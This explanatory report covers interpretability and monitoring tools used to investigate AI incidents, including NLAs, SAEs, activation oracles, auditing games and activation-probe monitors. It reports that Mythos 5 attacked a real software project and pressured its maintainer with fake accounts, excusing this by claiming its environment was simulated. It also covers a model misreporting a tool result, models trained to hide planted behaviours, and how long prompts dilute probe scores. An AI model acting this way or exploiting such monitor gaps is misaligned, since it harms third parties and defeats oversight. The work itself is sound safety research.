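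An NLA therefore begins as a summarizer of nearby text, and it may remain one. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this objection text inversion and reports testing it on versions of one base model that had each learned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. Given identical text, an NLA produced a different answer for each version, so it must have drawn on the activations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a small open model was usually better at identifying facts such as a writer's native language from NLA descriptions than from the writer's own text. NLAs can thus reveal more than a model states, but these results don't show that any particular sentence in a description does so.

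The template lens, or T-lens, is simpler. For a given word, researchers average the activations that the model computes just before that word across a large collection of text. They measure how closely a new activation resembles this average. A high score for "perhaps" means that the model is in a state like the one that usually comes before "perhaps", whether or not it goes on to write the word. The score doesn't indicate what the doubt is about.

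### What the activations showed

Anthropic applied the T-lens to sentences in which Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated. Scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, although the text contained no such hedging. The rate in a matched control was 8.2%, which would account for about 70% of the elevated scores. The rest could reflect doubt about the simulation or about something more ordinary, such as whether the next login would work.

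The NLA results were consistent with this. Of the 234 actions whose reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated, 44 (19%) came with an NLA signal that it was real. Anthropic reports that the surrounding text in these cases didn't contain the word "real" or any doubt that the environment was simulated, either of which might have explained the signal. At one point Mythos 5 wrote that it was on a simulated checkout page of the payments company Stripe, while the NLA output described a real Stripe page loading.

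It is hard to know how surprising 44 is, because Anthropic gives no comparison rate from a run in which the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 was also processing output from the real internet, and its activations could carry traces of that even if it had not concluded that the internet was real. The advice to trust an NLA's themes over its details is also hard to apply here, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims in the descriptions usually still fit the topic of the text. In this run the topic was often whether the internet was real or simulated, so the word "real" would fit even where it was wrong.

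Anthropic also looked for rationalization in 2,430 follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. An answer counted if at least ten of its tokens had descriptions suggesting rationalization in at least three of five repeated NLA readings. In total, 103 answers (4%) met this standard. One description read "building a justification for continuing".

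Anthropic offers a benign explanation for this result. In these answers the model was writing out an argument that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued with the task afterwards. The NLA may just have described the text. Repeating the reading five times guards against random error in the NLA, but not against a consistent tendency to describe such arguments this way.

The internal research model is a somewhat better control. Anthropic asked whether it would carry on if it knew for certain that its target was real, and in 225 of 300 answers the model indicated that it would not. In 210 of those 225, it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the targets were simulated, and 10 of the 210 showed the rationalization signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and chose to stop.

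This comparison doesn't rule out the benign reading, because a model that stops writes no argument for continuing, so the NLA has none to describe. The control may also be small. If it was the 15 remaining answers to that question, a signal that occurs at the same rate of about 5% would be missing from all of them by chance roughly half the time.

Comparing the two models is a little more informative. In the internal model's original reasoning, the NLAs consistently indicated rationalization at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Elsewhere, Anthropic found no sign that the model secretly believed its environment was real. So the tools don't detect hidden doubt in every transcript of this kind, though nobody knows how often they miss it.

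Anthropic calls the white-box results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" of a gap between what the model wrote and its internal state, which seems fair. The results support the hypothesis that Mythos 5 partly doubted its own story, which the other methods could hardly address. But the September explanation doesn't depend on them, since the evidence for biased reasoning and recklessness comes mainly from the isolated tool outputs, the follow-up questions and the reruns. Anthropic reports no white-box results for Opus 4.7, yet its diagnosis of that incident is arguably the clearest of the three.

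### Checks from outside Anthropic

A separate incident shows how much investigators can learn without examining a model's activations. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Mythos 5 and had deliberately allowed the model internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

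Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the model's situation just before the attack. They took the summary that the model relied on after compaction and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either asked the model about the maintainer or let it continue, with another program simulating the outside world. When asked, with about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. When allowed to continue with all 16, it still attacked in every rerun. When they also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

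Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that this supports motivated reasoning, which is much the same diagnosis as Anthropic's. They reached it by reading, questioning and resampling. The two teams shared their findings, so their conclusions weren't fully independent. Their results differ on one point. A single explicit line stopped Mythos 5's original plan in Anthropic's experiment, while explicit statements often failed in AISI's. Placement might explain the difference, because Anthropic put its line in the latest output, where its scope reminders also worked best, and AISI put its additions in a longer summary of earlier work.

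METR is investigating all four original incidents under an agreement with Anthropic that has an initial term of eight weeks and can be extended. It had published no findings by early December 2026. Two other METR reports on Anthropic from the autumn address different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on that risk report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

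For now, outsiders can check the transcript evidence more easily than the activation evidence. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can dispute the company's interpretation of the model's reasoning. Recomputing the activations requires the model's weights, which Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic's description of METR's access includes transcripts, staff and the ability to run the models, but doesn't mention activations.

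### The search for a cause in training

To find out how Mythos 5 came to reason in a biased way, Anthropic first measured biased reasoning across its models. It built 12 simulated scenarios that tended to provoke such reasoning, ran each five times per model, and had an AI grader score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Most models from Claude 4 onward had median scores between 5 and 7. Mythos 5 had a median of 4, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each had a median of 1.

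Mythos 5 therefore scored better on biased reasoning than several older models that behaved better. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, it took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6, which had one of the worst scores for biased reasoning. Biased reasoning may help a model justify an attack, but it doesn't seem to be enough to produce one.

The researchers then searched the records of the models' reinforcement learning. Mild biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's practice episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. If the training had been rewarding such reasoning, the rate should have risen.

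They also found behavior that more closely resembled the incident. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its environment was simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Many of these episodes came from computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The model was right that those environments were simulated, and Anthropic thinks that so much practice in simulations may make its models more likely to assume they are in one when they are unsure. But this behavior also became less common during training, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

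Anthropic is now reasonably confident that it was a mistake to leave early versions of several alignment environments out of training for the released version of Mythos 5. These environments are practice tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In a typical one, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. Anthropic had trained one version of the model with these environments and one without them. It left them out partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and it also changed some rewards in that version. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version.

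Anthropic later tested the environments more directly by training a new branch from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using a broader set of alignment environments. The checkpoint had a median score of 6 for biased reasoning. The new branch ended at 2, while the released Mythos 5, which came from the same checkpoint, ended at 4.

This is better evidence about how to repair the problem than any analysis of the finished model, because Anthropic changed the training and measured the result. It doesn't establish the original cause, because the score was already high at the shared checkpoint and fell in both branches. The missing environments explain at most why it didn't fall further. The scoring scenarios were also simulations, so the improvement may not carry over fully to a real run lasting a day or more.

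Anthropic does not report that activations led it to the alignment environments when it investigated the biased reasoning. Its staff already knew about these environments because they had removed them, and they measured the environments' effect by comparing training runs and grading the models' written output. NLAs did help trace a fault to training data in at least one other case, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages.

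## Does interpretability help investigators find causes in controlled tests?

Nobody knows for certain why Mythos 5 attacked PyPI, so nobody can check whether the NLA readings of that run were right. Controlled tests avoid this problem. Researchers either plant a fault in a model and see whether investigators find it, or measure what changes a model's behavior and see whether investigators can predict it.

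### SAEs and activation oracles

An SAE rewrites an activation *h* as a weighted sum of fixed directions,

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Each direction *d* is a feature, and the weight *f* measures how active that feature is. An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, but its training pushes nearly all the weights to zero at any one token. To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages where it is most active and writes a phrase that fits them. An investigator then picks a token in a transcript and gets the labels of the features most active there. At the token where the booking agent names the database, "production systems" would be a useful label. The labels can't include a concept for which the SAE has no feature, and a label may fit the passages used to write it without fitting the transcript under investigation.

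An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on diverse tasks and found that they matched or beat earlier interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks. In one common training task, a model is instructed to bring up a subject such as quantum mechanics. The oracle receives activations from the resulting conversation and must answer a question about that conversation, with the correct answer taken from the instruction.

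The booking firm's investigator could ask an oracle whether the agent believed the database was live, but the question could suggest the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question changed the scores by up to ten points. One oracle, asked about a model's response to a request involving electronic locks, made up a story about memorable brand names. Their training recipe was minimal, so better oracles may have these problems less often. An NLA isn't asked a question, so an unexpected theme in its output is somewhat stronger evidence.

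### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behavior into a model, and investigators try to find it. A tool's uplift is the share of games that investigators win with the tool minus the share they win without it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, introduced a game that later studies have often reused. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Some of the biases were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, investigators had to discover that the model was exploiting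 what it took to be flaws in its own scoring; finding a single bias wasn't enough. According to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, three of the four human teams succeeded.

People can't replay the same game once they know the answer, so later researchers used AI agents instead. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE was little more than a complicated way to search the training data for something incriminating.

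Anthropic reran the game with NLAs trained only on generic text. It reported that, without access to the model's training data, agents with NLAs won 12 to 15% of the time and agents without them won less than 3%. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer, and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

This is a real improvement, though the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The result depended on the setup. NLAs applied to a later layer of the model produced no mentions of reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented study, they found the study almost immediately, and NLAs didn't help.

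The NLAs barely increased the number of odd habits that agents found. They mainly helped agents connect a habit to its cause. This is closer to what incident investigators need, since they usually know the harmful behavior from the start.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

A single game is weak evidence of how a tool would do on a different fault, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They chose 14 behaviors, such as flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and skepticism about AI regulation, and planted each in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, the tougher of which explicitly penalized confessions.

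The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of tool and target.

The agent won 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The three best tools were all black-box, meaning they use only a model's inputs and outputs. Each had a helper model write many varied prompts for the target. The agent won 58.0% of the time with the tool that had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, 53.2% with the one that had it write the user's next message, and 51.6% with the one that put opening words into its answer. Without the helper, these techniques did no better than chat.

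White-box tools raised the average win rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned their behavior from documents and had the milder training against confession. On targets with the tougher training against confession, the tools lowered the average win rate by nearly four points. Activation oracles were among the better white-box tools, while SAEs gave little benefit overall on any type of target.

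SAEs did help in some cases. With chat alone, the agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about specific policies, and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. In another case, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped. When the agent made this model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the behavior.

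The comparison may be a little unfair to SAEs and activation oracles. They always read activations from the same 50 generic prompts, while the agent could hint to the helper what kinds of prompts to write. A behavior that appears only with certain users may have little effect on the activations for a generic prompt.

The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The SAE found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. One white-box tool misled the agent by adding a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations, which made models report faults they didn't have. The win rate with this tool fell to 22.3%. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator would probably make both mistakes less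 often.

### When a model gives false reasons

Prompting works well in these games partly because the models' answers reveal a lot about them. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested what happens when a model's explanations are missing or false. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labeled fields such as color and horsepower. Each model followed a secret rule that used one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to give the true reason for a decision, a third to give no reason, and a third to give a confident false reason based on unrelated fields.

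A language model acting as investigator received ten inputs, the target's decisions on them, and the output of one tool, then proposed a rule to explain the decisions. Another language model used that rule to predict the target's decisions on 90 new inputs, and the score was the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Evidence the investigator received | Target gives no reason | Target gives true reasons | Target gives false reasons |
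|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the target's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Examples and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients estimate how much a small change to a field would shift the model's output toward yes or no, and relevance patching refines the same idea. Circuit tracing is an attempt to map the chain of features that leads to an answer.

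When the target model told the truth, its own explanation was the best evidence. When it was silent or lied, relevance patching did best, beating the examples alone by about four or five points. Its advantage grew to about ten points when the investigator had only three examples, so relevance patching helped most when other evidence was scarce. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any of the three conditions.

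Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on uplift. Let *D* be the examples, *V* the stated reason, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. For an ideal investigator,

0 ≤ uplift in accuracy ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where *I* measures how much the tool's output adds to what the investigator already knows about the decision. If a true explanation gives away the rule, *I* is close to zero and no tool can help much. A real investigator can do worse than zero, because useless output can still mislead it.

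The SAE results suggest why access to activations isn't enough. The features showed which fields were in the input but revealed almost nothing about whether the model used them. Whether a field belonged to the secret rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but at most 2.3% for SAEs and another tool that reads the model's internal state.

A simple program that didn't use the models' internals scored 78.5% on the ones that lied, almost the same as relevance patching. It used the fact that every rule was a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, and took a vote among the trees that fitted the ten examples. So the investigator might have gained nearly as much by making better use of the examples. But someone investigating a real incident won't know what form the rule takes, and an agent's reason for deleting a database is unlikely to be one of ten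 labeled fields.

### Explaining mistakes that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* uses CHIVE, its automated pipeline of prompt edits, to test the tools on behavior that nobody deliberately trained into a model. The study's four researchers include the lead developer of activation oracles and two of the lead developers of NLAs, so they had little reason to want the tools to fail.

In one case a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script that contained this function:

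```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's output gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 responses misstated the range.

When CHIVE renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. With `upper` and `lower`, it appeared in about 57%. When CHIVE showed Gemma the function without the rest of the script, the error rate stayed at about 93%, so the surrounding code wasn't the cause. Gemma was relying on the meanings of the names, even though it often did the arithmetic correctly first.

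The study turns such experiments into counterfactual claims. For example, one claim is that renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` would change the rate at which Gemma makes the error by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the study drops anything in between. The false claims are plausible, because the AI investigator had thought each one worth testing.

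A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the transcript and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the transcript-only baseline, it has no other information. In the other conditions, it can make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. Its score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

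On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the transcript-only baseline scored 0.814. The score was 0.812 with SAEs, 0.810 with activation oracles and 0.808 with NLAs, so none of the tools improved on the baseline. The result was the same for a smaller model, for a model that reasoned before answering, and with more tool calls. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but still no tool beat the baseline. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, NLAs lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.654.

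Opus 4.8 used the tools, but they hurt its predictions about as often as they helped. In one success, Gemma misread a fragment of code produced by a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code. Opus 4.8 first attributed the mistake to the surrounding decompiler output. The NLA descriptions repeated the same wrong explanation without mentioning decompilers, which suggested a memorized association, and Opus 4.8 correctly revised its answer. In one failure, Gemma filled in a Twitch channel name that the user hadn't given, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

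The NLA descriptions almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. Of 479 claims where the edit did change the behavior, only 3 (0.6%) came with a description that explicitly stated the cause. Checking every token in the transcripts, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer hints were common, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved the score by only 0.001.

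The study differs from a real incident investigation in three ways. Predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. A real investigator could do both. Predictors were also given a specific claim to judge, whereas in an open investigation someone has to think of the hypothesis first. Finally, most of the transcripts were no more than 8,000 characters, short enough for a strong model to read in full. The transcript of Mythos 5's attack on PyPI is far longer, so a reader could miss much more.

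Investigators don't need to predict the effect of an edit they can test, and a full CHIVE investigation costs only $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model. The study treats its task as a proxy for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested drove a behavior. Failure on the proxy suggests that interpretability may also fail on those questions, but doesn't prove it. Reading the transcript is a strong alternative to interpretability for CHIVE's claims, but it may work much less well when the model never wrote its suspicion down.

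### Four NLA cases and what a model could guess

Defenders of NLAs often say that the tool is mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe four cases in which it did this, three of which involved faults.

- **Language switching.** Researchers used NLAs on the early Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in other languages. In one transcript with a Russian answer, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user's message reached the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian after researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.
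- **A misreported tool result.** Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 and relied on that, and a separate method that traces influences between features supported this.
- **Planning in poetry.** Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions already mentioned "rabbit". Researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into an activation and added it to the model's own. About half the time the rhyme changed.
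- **Answer thrashing.** Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 as the answer to a math problem although its own calculations kept giving 24. Researchers already suspected that it had memorized a wrong answer in training, and used NLAs to look into this.

*Would this change your answer?* tested how much of this a model could guess without the tool. It gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predates the NLA paper, a description of each behavior that left out the cause, and asked for the five most likely explanations. In every case, each model named the published cause in its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. For the misreported result and the answer thrashing, both models did so in all 10 attempts.

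A weakness of the test is that the people writing the descriptions already knew the answers and may have emphasized the telling details. The test also credits a correct guess that appears alongside two wrong ones, and an investigator would still have to find out which was right. But the need for that further step supports the study's main point. The booking firm's investigator had four plausible explanations for the deletion before looking at any activations. The hard part was telling them apart, and CHIVE found that the tools didn't help with that.

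In the language-switching case, interpretability adds some value beyond the guess. Opus 4.5 ranked the right cause first in only 3 of 10 attempts, and searching a company's training data takes a lot of resources. A reading that shows the model fixed on Russian from early in the prompt gives investigators a good reason to search the translated examples first.

### Tracing one wrong token

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried to explain ordinary benchmark failures by asking why a model preferred a wrong token to a right one. If ℓ is the score that a model gives a candidate for the next token, the quantity to explain is

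Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(right token).

The method works backwards through the model's layers and divides this difference among the input tokens. A positive share means the token pushed the model towards the mistake.

In one failure, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, but Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, used a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction had not made the model less likely to write one, though it clearly had that effect in a larger model from the same family. Giving too little weight to a relevant part of the input, as in this example, was the most common pattern across instruction following, agent tasks, coding and math. In other failures, the model gave too much weight to something irrelevant.

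The method needs a single token where the failure began and a replacement that lets the model succeed. Tan and colleagues found such a pair in only about 200 of 926 failures. The share ranged from 17% for long agent tasks to 41% for math. Even then, many of the math failures remained unexplained. All the models had fewer than 8 billion parameters.

It's also unclear how much an investigator learns from the common pattern. Saying that a model gave too little weight to "no commas" comes close to repeating that it used a comma. The study counts how often the patterns appear, but doesn't measure whether people with this evidence diagnose failures better than people who read the prompt. On average, hiding about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough to change the model's choice, so an engineer can use the scores to find which part of a prompt to rewrite. The scores would help less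 with the deleted hotel records, where the agent's mistake developed over several reasonable-looking steps.

### Convincing explanations from noise

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance.

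*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems. Researchers have used SAEs, probes, attribution methods and circuit analysis to obtain plausible explanations from networks with random weights, which have never learned anything. The paper describes a small demonstration in which 300 film reviews were passed through a randomly initialized language model and a probe was trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with some success. A random network still passes on information about which words it received, so a probe can use that information even though the network computes nothing about sentiment.

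A direct remedy is to run the same analysis on a randomized or partly trained copy of the network and report only results that exceed that baseline. An incident investigator could also run the tool on similar transcripts in which nothing went wrong. That kind of comparison is missing for the NLA signals that Mythos 5 was on the real internet.

Even in controlled tests, several incompatible explanations can fit the same behavior equally well. Large networks are also redundant, so if an investigator disables one pathway, another may compensate, and a real cause can appear to have no effect. These are good reasons to judge an explanation by how well it predicts new cases, as both Pando and CHIVE do.

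### Why planted faults may be easier to find

The kinds of tools that helped investigators in auditing games did not help with CHIVE's natural mistakes. A likely reason is that training a model on one narrow behavior leaves a conspicuous trace. In a model trained to keep a secret word, an investigator can look for concepts that are active just before the model answers but appear nowhere in the conversation. The Oxford study stood out in the same way, because a model would not normally represent the biases of reward models when asked for a recipe.

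Natural mistakes are often caused by something in the prompt. The names `max` and `min` caused Gemma's error, but anyone reading the script would expect the activations to represent those names, so an investigator who finds them there still can't tell whether they contributed to the error.

How easily investigators find a fault also depends on how researchers planted it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents describing a behavior were easier to investigate than models trained on examples of it. The document-trained models had learned a description of their own fault, which a tool or a clever prompt could bring out. Few real faults come with such a description. On the other hand, these models had also been trained not to confess, and investigators succeeded only 22.2% of the time on the hardest of them. A natural fault that the model has not been trained to hide may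 be easier to find by simply questioning or testing the model.

Distinguishing causes in the prompt from causes in training may be more useful. Nobody planted the language-switching fault, but it resembled a planted one because the activations represented Russian before anything in the text suggested it. Gemma's mistake about the decompiled code was similar, and the NLA helped there. If the booking agent deleted the records because of something it learned in training, its activations might contain a concept unrelated to hotel bookings. If it misread a label in the configuration file, the activations would probably contain the label, and the investigator would do better to change the label and run the agent again.

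## How does an activation probe work as a live monitor, and what does it cost?

A live monitor has to score every token of every conversation, nearly all of them harmless, before the agent's next command runs. That leaves no time for reruns, but an activation probe can keep up because its calculation is small.

### From an activation to a score

A linear probe multiplies each of the *d* numbers in an activation *h* by a fixed weight, sums the results and adds a constant *b*:

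*z* = *w*·*h* + *b* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*.

This total is the logit, and it can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The logit would be (1.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) − 1 = 1.5, and the score would be 0.82. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

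The weights come from labeled examples, with *y* = 1 for harmful and *y* = 0 for harmless. Training looks for the weights that minimize

loss = −*y* log(score) − (1 − *y*) log(1 − score),

which is small when the score is close to the label. Each training step moves the weights by a small multiple of (*y* − score)*h*. If a harmful example scores only 0.2, the step adds some of its activation to the weights, and similar activations will score higher next time. An example that already scores 0.99 changes almost nothing. The language model itself stays fixed throughout.

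The probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be what the developer intended. If every harmful example mentions hacking and no harmless one does, the probe learns to detect the topic of hacking. Kramár and colleagues therefore included harmless security questions in their training data, such as how attackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

### One decision for a whole text

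The probe produces a logit for each token, but the monitor has to classify the whole prompt. Averaging the logits, the obvious way to combine them, fails on long texts.

Suppose the probe gives harmful tokens a logit of 6 and harmless ones −2, and the monitor raises an alarm above 0. An attacker puts a 50-token request for malware into a 100-token prompt, and then into a 10,000-token prompt full of ordinary code. A third prompt has 10,000 tokens of harmless code, but the probe wrongly gives one of them a logit of 6.

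| How the monitor combines logits | Short prompt with attack | Long prompt with attack | Long harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 2.0 | −1.96 | −2.0 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Attention, 20-to-1 weighting | 5.6 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Highest average of 10 tokens in a row | 6.0 | 6.0 | −1.2 |

Averaging catches the short attack but misses the long one, even though both contain the same malicious request. Taking the maximum catches both but also flags the harmless prompt, and such false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million crosses the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of triggering a false alarm.

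Attention pooling is a weighted average in which the probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. A second learned vector *q* sets the weights:

combined logit = Σ *e*^(*q*·*h*ᵢ) *z*ᵢ / Σ *e*^(*q*·*h*ᵢ).

In the example, each suspicious token counts as much as 20 ordinary ones. That is enough in the short prompt, but in the long one, 9,950 ordinary tokens still outweigh 50 suspicious ones. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would work at 10,000 tokens but fail at a million. Taking the highest average over a short window works on all three prompts because it doesn't depend on the length of the text and requires several suspicious tokens in a row.

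To set the alarm threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted average of error rates on their validation data. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2. A rise of one percentage point in false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as a rise of ten points in missed attacks. The weights reflect a judgment about how much inconvenience to accept to avoid missing an attack, given that real attacks are rare.

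### Probes on million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, and tested them on much longer prompts made by surrounding requests with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For comparison, they also had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's cheaper and faster model, act as text monitors and classify the same prompts.

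| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
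| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The first three rows follow the pattern of the invented example. Averaging and plain attention missed the attack amid the surrounding code. The moving average found it but also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Training the attention probe on long prompts solved the problem at 22 times the training cost, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The windowed design did nearly as well after training only on short prompts, and the researchers chose it for further experiments.

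They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to design a probe. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a version of maximum pooling with a weighted error of 2.5%. The differences between the leading probes were too small to show which was best.

Flash had a slightly lower weighted error than the selected probe, but the probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. Their mistakes were also different. The probe missed twice as many attacks that another model had disguised as stories, but only 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.)

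These differences make it worthwhile to combine the two. The probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and passes the uncertain ones in between to Flash. The combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of sending everything to Flash, though the error bars are wide. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

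Google has since deployed probes against cyberattacks in the public versions of Gemini, and the study's findings informed their design. The error rates above come from test sets, not from real Gemini traffic, and they cover only what users send to the model. The hotel developer's request to remove duplicates was harmless, so even a perfect input monitor would have let it through.

### A probe that decides when to call a classifier

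*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange, including the model's answer, as the model writes, using activations from all layers. In the paper's tests, using fewer layers let more attacks through.

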